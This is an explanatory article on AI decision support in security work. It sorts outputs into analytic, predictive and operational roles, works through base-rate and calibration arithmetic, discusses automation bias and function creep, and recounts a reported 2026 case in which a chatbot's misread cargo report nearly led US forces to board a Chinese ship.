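# AI decision support in security work: analysis, prediction and operations

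## What AI decision support is and how its errors are measured

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations that they use to make decisions. Armed forces, intelligence services, police, guards and computer network defenders use these systems in three roles. In the analytic role, the system produces a claim about what is or was the case, such as an English translation of an intercepted radio message. In the predictive role, it produces a probability, score or ranking for something that has not happened or is not yet known to have happened, such as a 20% chance that a border post will be attacked this week. In the operational role, it proposes, prepares or carries out an action, such as isolating an infected computer from its network.

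*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), limits the term "decision support" to software that serves a human decision and excludes software that decides by itself. In practice, an operational program can fall into either category, since a change of settings may let it carry out actions it previously only proposed. Holland Michel notes that target recognition and planning tools built to advise people could also work inside autonomous weapons.

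A single product can also fill several roles. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mostly American military systems in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They sorted the advertised tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and found that vendors' products often cross these categories. The ICRC illustrates the trend with two tools assessing the same vehicle. The simpler tool classifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle, while the more ambitious one gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The roles therefore describe individual outputs, and a user may see outputs from several roles on one screen.

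### From written rules to learned models

Computers supported security decisions before the term "decision support system" existed. According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, the first data-driven example was probably SAGE, an air defence system for North America completed in 1962. The term came from business schools. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton introduced it in 1971 for systems that help with decisions for which no complete routine exists. A few years earlier, Scott Morton had tested such a system with managers who planned the production of laundry equipment. Steven Alter later studied 56 systems in the field and sorted them into seven types, ranging from electronic file drawers, which only gave access to data, to "suggestion models", which worked out a specific decision for a well-understood task.

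Early decision support tools gave advice by following rules that people had written. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, used such rules to help physicians diagnose blood diseases from symptoms. Early tools also relied heavily on decision trees, which lead the user through a series of questions to an answer. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, and an expert can trace why. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Rules work poorly when a problem has too many conditions to write down. Developers found that rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as the rules multiplied.

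With machine learning, developers no longer have to write the rules. They give the program many labelled examples, and it derives a statistical model from them. It then identifies a missile by how closely an object resembles the things labelled "missile" in its training data. Many trained image classifiers always return the same answer for the same picture, so the ICRC report is too sweeping when it warns that such systems may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. But a slightly different picture can change the answer, and the user may have no way to find out why.

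Large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing, are the latest addition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations among the uses that vendors advertise. *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) traces the American Maven system from image analysis in 2017 to a platform that, by 2024–26, let officers question operational databases in ordinary language and obtain proposed courses of action. This kind of change makes the system easier to use but harder to test. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations in which a system with a single chat window identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to a remote vehicle. A buyer who tests the system on one of those tasks learns little about how well it does the others.

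### Where support enters a decision

Military writers usually place these tools within the OODA loop, a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea, developed it in the 1970s from air combat, where the pilot who went through the steps faster than his opponent had the advantage. Observing means taking in information from the senses and instruments. Orienting means interpreting that information in light of training, experience and culture. The person then decides, acts and observes the results, which starts the cycle again.

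AI can support every step. Suppose a camera at a depot films movement by the fence. One program detects the movement (observe), and another labels it a person rather than a deer and locates the person beside a known gap in the fence (orient). A third estimates how likely the person is to enter and ranks the possible responses (decide), and a fourth locks the inner gate (act). The analytic role falls mainly in the first two steps and the operational role in the last two, while prediction informs both the assessment of the situation and the choice of response. Wood and colleagues describe military decision support similarly, placing data processing in the first two steps and the generation and ranking of options in the third.

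The attraction of AI decision support is speed. In an experiment published in 2003 and cited in the ICRC report, a tool for developing and criticising courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. But Boyd came to see orientation (making sense of the situation), and not speed alone, as central. Raska (2025) builds on this point in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, warning that a model trained on past data may speed up orientation while adding new confusion about what is happening. In the depot example, if the second program mistakes a maintenance worker for an intruder, the third and fourth programs will work quickly and correctly on a false premise. A user therefore first needs to know how often a system makes such mistakes, and of which kind.

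### Counting false alarms and misses

A system that flags some cases and lets others pass can err by flagging a harmless case or missing a real threat. For example, a hypothetical monitoring tool examines 1,000,000 network events in a day, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 99% of the hostile events and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
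| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The table gives four measures. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 99 out of 100, or 99%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind the system is meant to detect, 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%, so an analyst who opens one of the day's alarms at random has about a 1 in 100 chance of finding an attack.

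The first three measures determine the fourth:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of all events that are both hostile and flagged. The denominator adds the proportion that are harmless and flagged, so it covers every alarm. With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099, the second term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999, and the quotient is about 0.0098.

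The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to computer security, starting with a medical test that has these same rates. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test for it is right 99% of the time, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error that statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

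He then assumed a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Recall mattered much less. When he lowered it from 100% to 70% at the lower false positive rate, precision fell only from 66% to 58%. The same is true of the invented tool above. Perfect recall would leave its precision at about 1%, but cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%. A base rate of one in 100 would also raise precision to about 50%, without any change to the tool.

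How much work these error rates create depends on how much data the system processes. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of the data packets passing through it. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts if each handled twelve an hour. Counting by packet gives a high figure because one connection consists of many packets, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when data are analysed by session. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the system counts as a case.

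Researchers disagree about whether low precision makes a tool useless. Axelsson believed, without having tested it, that a security officer who mostly met false alarms would soon ignore all of them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attacks that misuse a computer's own legitimate commands. It reports many more false positives than expected and attributes them to the base rate, but still favors having analysts sift through the extra alerts over risking a missed attack. Whether a low-precision tool is useful depends largely on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed attack does. The invented tool reduces a million events to about 10,000 and loses only one attack, which is a great help if a second, independent check takes a millisecond but very little help if each check takes an analyst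 five minutes.

### Figures that mislead

The measure buyers hear most often is accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. The invented tool is 99% accurate. A program that never raised an alarm would miss every attack but still be 99.99% accurate, because nearly every event is harmless. Erbacher concludes that accuracy should not be used to judge intrusion detection.

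Precision can also mislead if it comes from an unrepresentative test. Erbacher mentions one research data set in which 40% of the cases were real positives. With the same recall and false positive rate, the invented tool would show a precision of 98.5% on such a set but still only 1% in service. A buyer who knows the recall, the false positive rate and a plausible base rate for the place of use can calculate the precision there with the formula. The base rate is usually an estimate, and so is recall, since nobody has a list of the attacks that went unnoticed. Precision is easier to establish in service because checking a random sample of the alarms is enough.

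The same name can also refer to different measures. Erbacher found that researchers used "false alarm rate" for at least four quantities, including the false positive rate and the share of alarms that are false. For the invented tool, the false positive rate is 1%, while 99% of alarms are false. "Detection rate" meant recall in most papers but precision in at least one. Readers therefore cannot compare two products' figures without knowing the formula behind each.

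Many systems also produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it becomes an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. Engineers plot recall against the false positive rate at different thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) explains that this curve helps to settle the trade-off between the two rates. Both are 100% if the system flags everything and zero if it flags nothing. If a vendor quotes the best recall from one threshold and the best false positive rate from another, the system cannot achieve both at once.

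### When the output is a probability

When a system states a probability instead of raising an alarm, evaluators can check its calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose, in the ICRC's example of a vehicle identified with 85% confidence, an evaluator collects 200 vehicles to which the system gave that figure and finds out what they were. If about 170 were enemy tanks, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 were, it was right 60% of the time and its stated confidence was too high. A single vehicle isn't enough to test calibration, because an 85% claim allows for being wrong about one time in seven. A system that is well calibrated in one setting may also be poorly calibrated in another. A model tuned where half of all vehicles are tanks will tend to give probabilities that are too high in a town where hardly any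 are.

Good calibration does not by itself make a system useful. A program that gave each of the million events above a 0.01% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find an attack. Some uncertainty also remains however much a system improves. Probasco and colleagues explain this with a fair coin. One can learn from enough tosses that heads comes up half the time, but the next toss remains as uncertain as before. They see the same kind of uncertainty in where an enemy will move.

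### The person beside the system

All these figures describe the software, but in decision support a person decides what to do with the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. The oversight clause of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions only the first tendency, "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Missing what the tool does not flag matters just as much when the tool has imperfect recall. Experiments can test how well people catch either kind of error.

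Two further terms describe what the person can do. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts by itself but a person watches and can stop it. American weapons policy uses nearly the same words, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) adds "out of the loop" for weapons that select and engage targets with no further intervention. The *Defense Primer* (2023) counts certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons because an operator selected the target, although the operator's part may end at launch.

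## How to tell whether a system analyses, predicts or acts

Product names and sales descriptions seldom show which of a system's outputs are claims, which are forecasts and which are actions. Four questions, asked of each output separately, give a better indication:

1. What would show it to be wrong: a present or past fact, a later event, or the consequences of an act?
2. What happens if nobody responds to it?
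3. Who uses it next, and for what?
4. How quickly can someone undo the result?

Asking what would show an output to be wrong is usually enough to tell whether a system analyses, predicts or acts. The answers to the other questions show how far a mistake can spread before someone stops it, and they sometimes change the classification.

### One container, three outputs

At a hypothetical port, a shipping line submits a ship's manifest, or cargo list, before the ship arrives. Software reads the manifest and records that one container is listed as holding ceramic tiles. It then compares the entry with earlier shipments and estimates a 12% chance that the container holds contraband. Finally, it places a hold on the container, which keeps it in the yard until customs officers have inspected it. An officer sees all three outputs on one screen, under one product name.

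| | Manifest reading | 12% score | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would show it to be wrong? | The manifest | Inspections of many containers with that score | The costs and finds that follow |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The entry stays in the database | The score stays on the screen | The container stays in the yard |
| Who uses it next, and for what? | The scoring program, to estimate the risk | The program that places holds | The inspection team, to plan its day |
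| How quickly can someone undo it? | In seconds | In seconds, until a hold follows | In minutes, but not the delay |
| Role | Analytic | Predictive | Operational |

Software reads a cargo manifest correctly if its output matches the document. This is true even if the exporter lied, so that the manifest says "ceramic tiles" but the container is full of cigarettes. An officer who takes "ceramic tiles" as a fact about the container is relying on the exporter's claim, which nobody has checked.

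The score is harder to classify. In one sense it concerns a present fact, since the contraband is either already in the container or not. It counts as a prediction because nobody at the port knows that fact yet, and only a later inspection will reveal it. A useful test is whether a competent person with the same data could confirm the output straight away. Anyone can check the reading against the manifest, but studying shipping records can't confirm that a container holds contraband. By this test, the label "tank" on a clear photograph is analysis, even if the program gives it a confidence of 85%. A blurred picture of something under netting is a borderline case, because an expert may be no better able than the software to identify it.

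To check the score's calibration, the port would have to inspect many such containers. Out of 500, about 60 should hold contraband.

The hold is neither true nor false, and an empty search does not make it a mistake. Suppose an inspection costs the port and the cargo's owner €600 in total. Holding the container is worthwhile if

0.12 × value of finding the contraband > €600,

which means that a find must be worth more than €5,000. If a staff shortage doubles the cost of inspections, a find must be worth more than €10,000, although the chance of contraband has not changed. The step from a prediction to an action therefore always brings in a judgement about costs and benefits. Somebody made that judgement, perhaps without noticing, when setting the score at which the software places a hold.

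### Defaults and delays

The port's managers can choose what happens if nobody responds to a hold. They could let each hold take effect at once and last until an officer lifts it. They could instead require an officer to approve each hold first, in which case the container leaves if the officer is busy.

The American Patriot air defence system offers the same kind of choice, with much higher stakes. In both modes the system detects and selects a target, but in manual mode the operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without the operator. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use this example to argue that what a system does can depend on how it is configured and commanded and on its rules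 of engagement, not on its built-in properties.

Users should also ask what happens to the cases that a system does not flag, because any tool that filters can have real consequences for those cases too. At the invented port, a container with a score of 2% leaves through the gate without anyone looking at it. No officer decides to release it, and nobody is prompted on screen to object.

The time needed to undo a result includes both the time until someone discovers the error and the time needed to reverse it. An officer can lift a mistaken hold on a refrigerated container in five minutes, but if the owner does not complain until the next morning, the fruit inside may have spoiled. Correcting data also takes longer than it appears to, because changing an entry in the port's database does not change the copies other agencies have already received. A strike on a building cannot be undone, so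 every check has to come before it.

### When the use changes

A classification holds only for a particular use. Function creep is the use of an output for a purpose it was not made or tested for. It can happen without any change to the software, so a technical review of the product may miss it.

Suppose the police obtain the port's scores and start searching the drivers who collect containers scored at 12%. Of 1,000 such containers, 120 hold contraband, but the driver knows about it in only 20 cases. The score is still accurate for containers, but only 2% of the drivers are involved in smuggling. An officer who reads "12%" as the chance that a driver is guilty overstates that chance sixfold. The police would need to test the score again for this purpose, and probably replace it.

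The same face recognition output can be used in very different ways. Clearview AI, an American company, offered Ukraine a system that matches faces against images collected from the internet. Wood and colleagues think it likely that Ukraine would use it to identify the dead, spot possible enemy combatants, screen people at checkpoints and expose misinformation. Each use relies on the same kind of output, a claim that two pictures show the same person. If a match is false, the wrong family might be told of a death, or soldiers at a checkpoint might detain a civilian.

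Scores made for one purpose can likewise be used for another. The American National Security Agency reportedly ran phone records from Pakistan through a program called Skynet, which gave high scores to people whose travel and contacts suggested that they were couriers for terrorist groups. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) says that these scores helped to inform drone strikes, although they were probably only one part of how targets were identified. A score may be reliable enough for choosing whom to watch but far too unreliable for choosing whom to kill, because a false positive then means the death of an innocent person rather than some wasted surveillance.

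A new use counts as function creep only if nobody has tested the system for it. The Maven system, which began with image analysis, helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in February 2024, after 12 months of digital exercises. Whether such exercises are an adequate test depends on how closely they resemble the real task. Blanchard and Bruun list failure on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar environments among the known limits of AI.

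Users should therefore repeat the four questions whenever a new group receives an output, someone changes a threshold or a default, or engineers connect the system to other equipment. New connections deserve particular attention because they can remove a step at which a person used to intervene. Blanchard and Bruun mention some experimental programmes in which developers have linked decision support to fire-control systems so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for its user.

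### Other ways to divide the field

The division into analytic, predictive and operational roles is a working tool, as no standard division exists. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) find "no single, clean definition" of AI decision support in the literature.

The closest published divisions also have three parts. The ICRC lists analyses, recommendations and predictions as the outputs of decision support. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish description and analysis; prediction and extrapolation; and prescription, which means recommending a course of action. They add that many systems do more than one of these. Both divisions stop at recommendations because both sources define decision support as help for a person who decides. The operational role also includes actions that software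 prepares or carries out.

The breadth of the operational category is useful for following a product whose settings change, but it also groups a suggestion that an officer can ignore with an action completed before anyone sees it. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision an output needs. A user also has to know what happens if nobody responds.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the field by what the software does with information. They describe an AI decision support system as one that performs all of six functions:

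- **Ingest:** it takes in data of many kinds and organises them into a knowledge base.
- **Generate:** it produces information suited to each user's part in a decision.
- **Enable:** it lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate:** it performs some of the steps needed to carry out a decision.
- **Share:** it passes its knowledge base, or parts of it, to other authorised users.
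- **Interface:** it exchanges data directly with existing information and combat systems.

A program that only translates intercepted messages would not fit this description, though it would count as decision support under the ICRC's. A single function can also include more than one of the three roles. Under "generate", for example, the study lists a tool that shows a logistics planner which units are most likely to run short of ammunition and offers options for resupplying them. Identifying those units is a prediction, while the resupply options are an operational proposal, and a buyer would have to test them differently.

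The six functions are more useful for finding out where an output can go. "Automate" and "interface" are the functions that let an output trigger action beyond the screen, as when the Maven Smart System sends fire orders to artillery units after a person approves them. A buyer could use the functions to map a platform's connections, then apply the four questions to whatever passes through them.

Systems can also be divided by where they are used in a military operation. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Grand-Clément (2023) identifies 18 "upstream" tasks in command and control, information management, logistics and training, which come before the "downstream" tasks of selecting and engaging targets. She expects AI to meet less controversy in some upstream tasks, perhaps because it is less visible there, but notes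 that upstream work affects what happens downstream. A system's distance from the weapon is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do.

Blanchard and Bruun mainly distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons, which American policy describes as having the human "out of the loop". Such weapons do not need AI, and some writers count landmines among them. They work only during an attack, while decision support can contribute from the first target lists to the damage assessment. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, but if a decision support system makes the same error, a person must believe the output and act on it before it causes harm.

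This distinction can have legal consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support does. The ICRC has argued that the duty covers decision support that is built into weapon platforms or influences how armed forces use their weapons. On a narrower reading, calling a product "decision support" could exempt it from a review it would otherwise need.

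### Three hard cases

Target nomination mixes analysis, prediction and operations. Israel's Gospel system, as Wood and colleagues describe it, uses drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, bridges, tunnels and similar objects. Israel states that a person must approve any lethal or destructive action. A nomination still belongs in the operational role, because it proposes an irreversible attack to someone deciding whether to carry it out. It also rests on analytic claims, such as whether a building stores weapons, which investigators can later check. Evaluators need to test these claims and the scores behind the nomination separately, because the system might be right about the weapons but propose a strike at an hour when the school next door is full.

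Risk scores become hard to classify when people treat them as orders. Suppose an officer at the invented port must approve every hold, and officers have approved the last 2,000 proposed holds in about four seconds each. The approvals alone prove little, because the proposals may all have been good. But four seconds is too short to open a manifest, so the score and its threshold in effect determine which containers stay in the yard. Blanchard and Bruun describe the military version of this problem, in which a decision support system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon if operators passively approve its recommendations. The port's manager should likewise supervise the score as if it placed the holds by itself.

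In automated blocking, nobody decides individual cases, even nominally. A hypothetical security program, for example, blocks any internet address whose score for hostile activity exceeds 0.95. The program falls outside Holland Michel's definition of decision support, but it is still operational, and its score is still a prediction that evaluators can test. A person also made a decision by choosing the 0.95 threshold. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point about autonomous weapons, which apply general decisions that people made in advance to the particular targets they encounter. Oversight of the blocking program has to cover the choice of threshold and the conditions for reviewing it, because a block has already taken effect by the time an operator sees it.

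### Advice that shapes the decision

A more basic objection is that advice can shape a decision even when a person makes it. Suppose a customs officer has time to look at 20 containers out of 3,000 and the software ranks them. She chooses freely among the top 20, but because of the ranking she never considers the other 2,980. Blanchard and Bruun raise the same concern about software that prioritises targets, since it influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a recommendation is presented may also predispose people to accept it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement when it may weaken it.

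The problem grows when a product merges several steps. According to Holland Michel's report, a complex system may combine analyses that people used to carry out one by one, leaving the user with a single judgement about whether to rely on the result. If the screen at the port showed only "hold container", an officer could not notice a misread manifest or judge whether a 12% chance justified the delay.

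The objection shows that having a person make the final decision is not enough to justify light oversight of a system, though it is often given as a reason. It also means that evaluators should test both the accuracy of each output and what users see, including the order of a list and the cases missing from it. The distinction between analysis, prediction and action is still useful, because a translation, a probability and a hold call for different kinds of evidence.

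Wood and colleagues observe that a tool for intelligence analysis and a tool for nominating targets may make the same mistakes, equally often and equally badly, and differ only in the significance of their output. Suppose an image classifier mistakes 3 out of 100 farm trucks for rocket launchers. These errors would inflate an estimate of enemy strength in a weekly intelligence summary, but would put farmers at risk of being killed if they appeared on a list of proposed targets. The same test can measure the error rate in both cases, but a rate that is tolerable for the summary may be unacceptable for the list.

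The software in an analytic tool may be no different from that in an operational one. Wood and colleagues nevertheless see a difference in what people hand over. Intelligence tools mostly take over analytical work, while target-nominating tools may let people hand over the choice of who might live or die. Blanchard and Bruun call the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "more porous" than the labels suggest, and regard a strict separation in policy debates as a choice made by policymakers. The same criticism applies to classifying whole products as analysis, prediction or operations. These labels are easier to defend when they describe one output in one use, and they can become wrong if that use changes. If a targeting officer starts to draw up strike lists from a weekly summary, the summary's count of rocket launchers needs the same scrutiny as a target nomination.

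## Finding, translating and summarising intelligence

Software can carry out most of the steps that produce a count of rocket launchers in a weekly summary. Each step shortens its input, so a reader of the summary cannot see what the earlier steps dropped or got wrong. In a hypothetical case, an army wants to know whether an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse outside a border town. Its analysts have drone pictures, intercepted phone calls and a national vehicle registry.

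### From the sensor to the database

Sensors collect far more than people can examine, so software often screens the material first. During the American war with Iran in 2026, AI tools did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis, according to a spokesperson for US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East (interviewed in Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The Maven system alone draws on more than 150 data sources.

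Suppose the army intercepts 40,000 calls in a day and its screening program passes on the 400 with the highest relevance scores. Nobody listens to the rest. If an armed group's quartermaster avoids the words that the program associates with weapons, the program rejects his calls, and analysts can't tell from the 400 that any are missing. They could check by listening to a random sample of the rejected calls. Two relevant calls in a sample of 200 would suggest about 400 among all the rejected calls, though so small a sample gives only a rough estimate.

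An object detector computes boxes from a picture's pixels and gives each one a label and a score. It drops boxes with low scores and, where several overlap, usually keeps the one that scores highest. The output omits everything outside the boxes and any object for which the detector has no label. In the drone picture, it might mark a truck beside the warehouse with a score of 0.91 and ignore the crates under a tarpaulin. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* notes that unfamiliar surroundings cause further errors. A box also describes only the moment of the photograph, so if the database stores the label without the time, a truck can still appear to be there days after it left.

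Speech recognition software outputs the words most likely to have produced the recorded sounds and discards the alternatives, along with the speaker's tone and hesitations. Translation software then treats this transcript as correct and produces the most likely English text. Suppose a man says on a call that "the pipes" will reach the warehouse on Thursday, and the local word for pipes is also slang for rockets. The translation has to use one English word or the other, and either choice hides the ambiguity. The English will read just as smoothly even if the recording was poor.

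Even a perfect translation may leave a message's meaning unclear. Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* recounts that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American analysts disagreed about which place the Japanese meant by "AF" in their messages. Some thought it was Hawaii and others a location in the Aleutians. To settle the question, the garrison on Midway falsely reported in an unencrypted radio message that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water, showing that AF was Midway. The ruse gave the analysts evidence that could distinguish between the possible readings, which collecting more messages about "AF" might never have done.

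Record-linking software compares names, phone numbers, dates and similar details, estimates how likely two records are to refer to the same person or thing, and joins the pairs that score high enough. In the invented case, the drone picture shows four of the seven characters on the truck's number plate. Of 300,000 registered vehicles, 30 fit those characters, and five of these are trucks of the right colour from the same district. If nothing else separates the five, a program that picks one has a 20% chance of being right. Once the program has written an owner's name beside the picture, later users see the truck as identified. The registry may also be out of date, so even a perfect match could lead to a man who sold the truck two years ago.

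Commercial platforms do this on a much larger scale. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, ships' position signals and social media posts. Palantir claims that the product can alert users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. The Daily Herald reported that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements by cross-checking ship and flight data. A buyer also needs to know how many of these results were correct, which the totals do not show.

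### What a language model drops and adds

When an analyst asks a chatbot about a collection of documents, a search program usually selects some passages and passes them to the language model with the question. The model then builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from the continuations it computes as likely. Passages that the search missed cannot influence the answer. The model may also drop dates, doubts and contradictions from the passages it receives, since a summary has to leave out most of the text. For example, it can easily change "he may have meant rockets" to "he referred to rockets".

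The model can also invent content, which is known as hallucination. It generates a likely continuation of the text, and a likely sentence may be false or absent from the sources. If many documents about weapons stores mention guards, a summary of the warehouse file might mention guards nobody has seen. An analyst can catch such inventions by tracing each sentence of the summary back to a source passage. Finding omissions requires reading at least some of the originals, because an omission leaves no sentence to trace.

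Software may also put the result into the standard layout of an intelligence report. The layout adds no facts, but it can hide where the text came from. An analyst who reads an answer in a chat window can see that a program wrote it, but a commander who receives a document with the usual headings and numbered paragraphs will tend to assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence.

### How much time the tools save

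The main published benefit is speed. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision could cut the time an analyst needs to go through video from uncrewed vessels from "hours and hours and hours" to 45 minutes, Fox News reported. During the Iran war, a tool at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds. An official said this used to take four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that DefenseScoop, which interviewed the official, reported no independent verification of the time saved.

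Both figures are officials' claims about how long it takes to produce an output. Neither comes with an error rate or includes the time to check the result. The same official said about half of the 33 tools built early in the war were still in use. This suggests users found many of them worth keeping, but it does not show how accurate they were.

A proper trial would give two groups of analysts the same material, let only one group use the tool, and compare both groups' results with an answer key that neither had seen. Suppose four analysts work by hand for three hours each and miss 5% of the important items, while one analyst with the tool spends two hours reading and checking its summary and misses 12%. The tool saves ten hours, which is probably worth the extra missed items for a routine cargo report but not for a warning of attack. Stopping the clock when the summary appeared would make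 the tool look even faster, but would not show whether the summary was fit to use.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the American military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

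The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

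Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

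The whole account rests on four unnamed sources. Only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, so there is no official confirmation or denial. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

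CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so the nature of the error is uncertain. The chatbot may have invented a cargo that appeared in none of its sources, or it may have misread a real entry, for example by treating an ordinary industrial pump as a part for enriching uranium. An analyst who looked for the supporting passage would have caught an invention at once. A misreading would have been harder to catch, because the analyst would have found a passage and needed knowledge of such equipment to see the mistake.

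TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the material. The checks listed below as missing are therefore inferred from how far the error travelled.

| Step | What happened | Check that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest | Reading the original material and asking a cargo specialist what it described |
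| Combination | The chatbot merged open sources with signals intelligence | Tracing the nuclear claim to a particular passage in a particular source |
| Formatting | AI turned the findings into a standard report | Marking which statements came from a chatbot |
| Circulation | The report went out across the military | Review by a second analyst with access to the originals |
| Preparation | Commanders readied aircraft and boarding teams | Separate confirmation of the cargo before forces moved |

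Officials eventually carried out a check that worked, but they did so after aircraft had taken off, when little time was left and a great deal of effort was already directed towards boarding. An analyst could have done the same check more easily at their desk by comparing one claim with one set of documents.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. These are impressions, though *From Reliability to Fit* also mentions numerous examples of automation bias. One source said AI had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence services too. Outsiders can't tell how common the problem is without a count of such cases and of the reports that analysts prepared with AI and got right.

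### One source that looks like many

News coverage of the ship shows how a single source can seem to be several. Ynetnews, The Maritime Executive, Outlook India, Hindustan Times, TechRadar and The Straits Times (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026) all retell CNN's report. A program that counted articles would find seven accounts of the incident, including CNN's own, but they all come from one investigation with four people behind it.

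Details also changed in the retelling. CNN reported components of a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline referred to "nuclear arms on board". Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that the supposed cargo was bound for Iran, although according to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify the ship's destination. An intelligence claim can grow in the same way as it passes from a field report to a database and then to a summary, especially if each version cites only the one before it.

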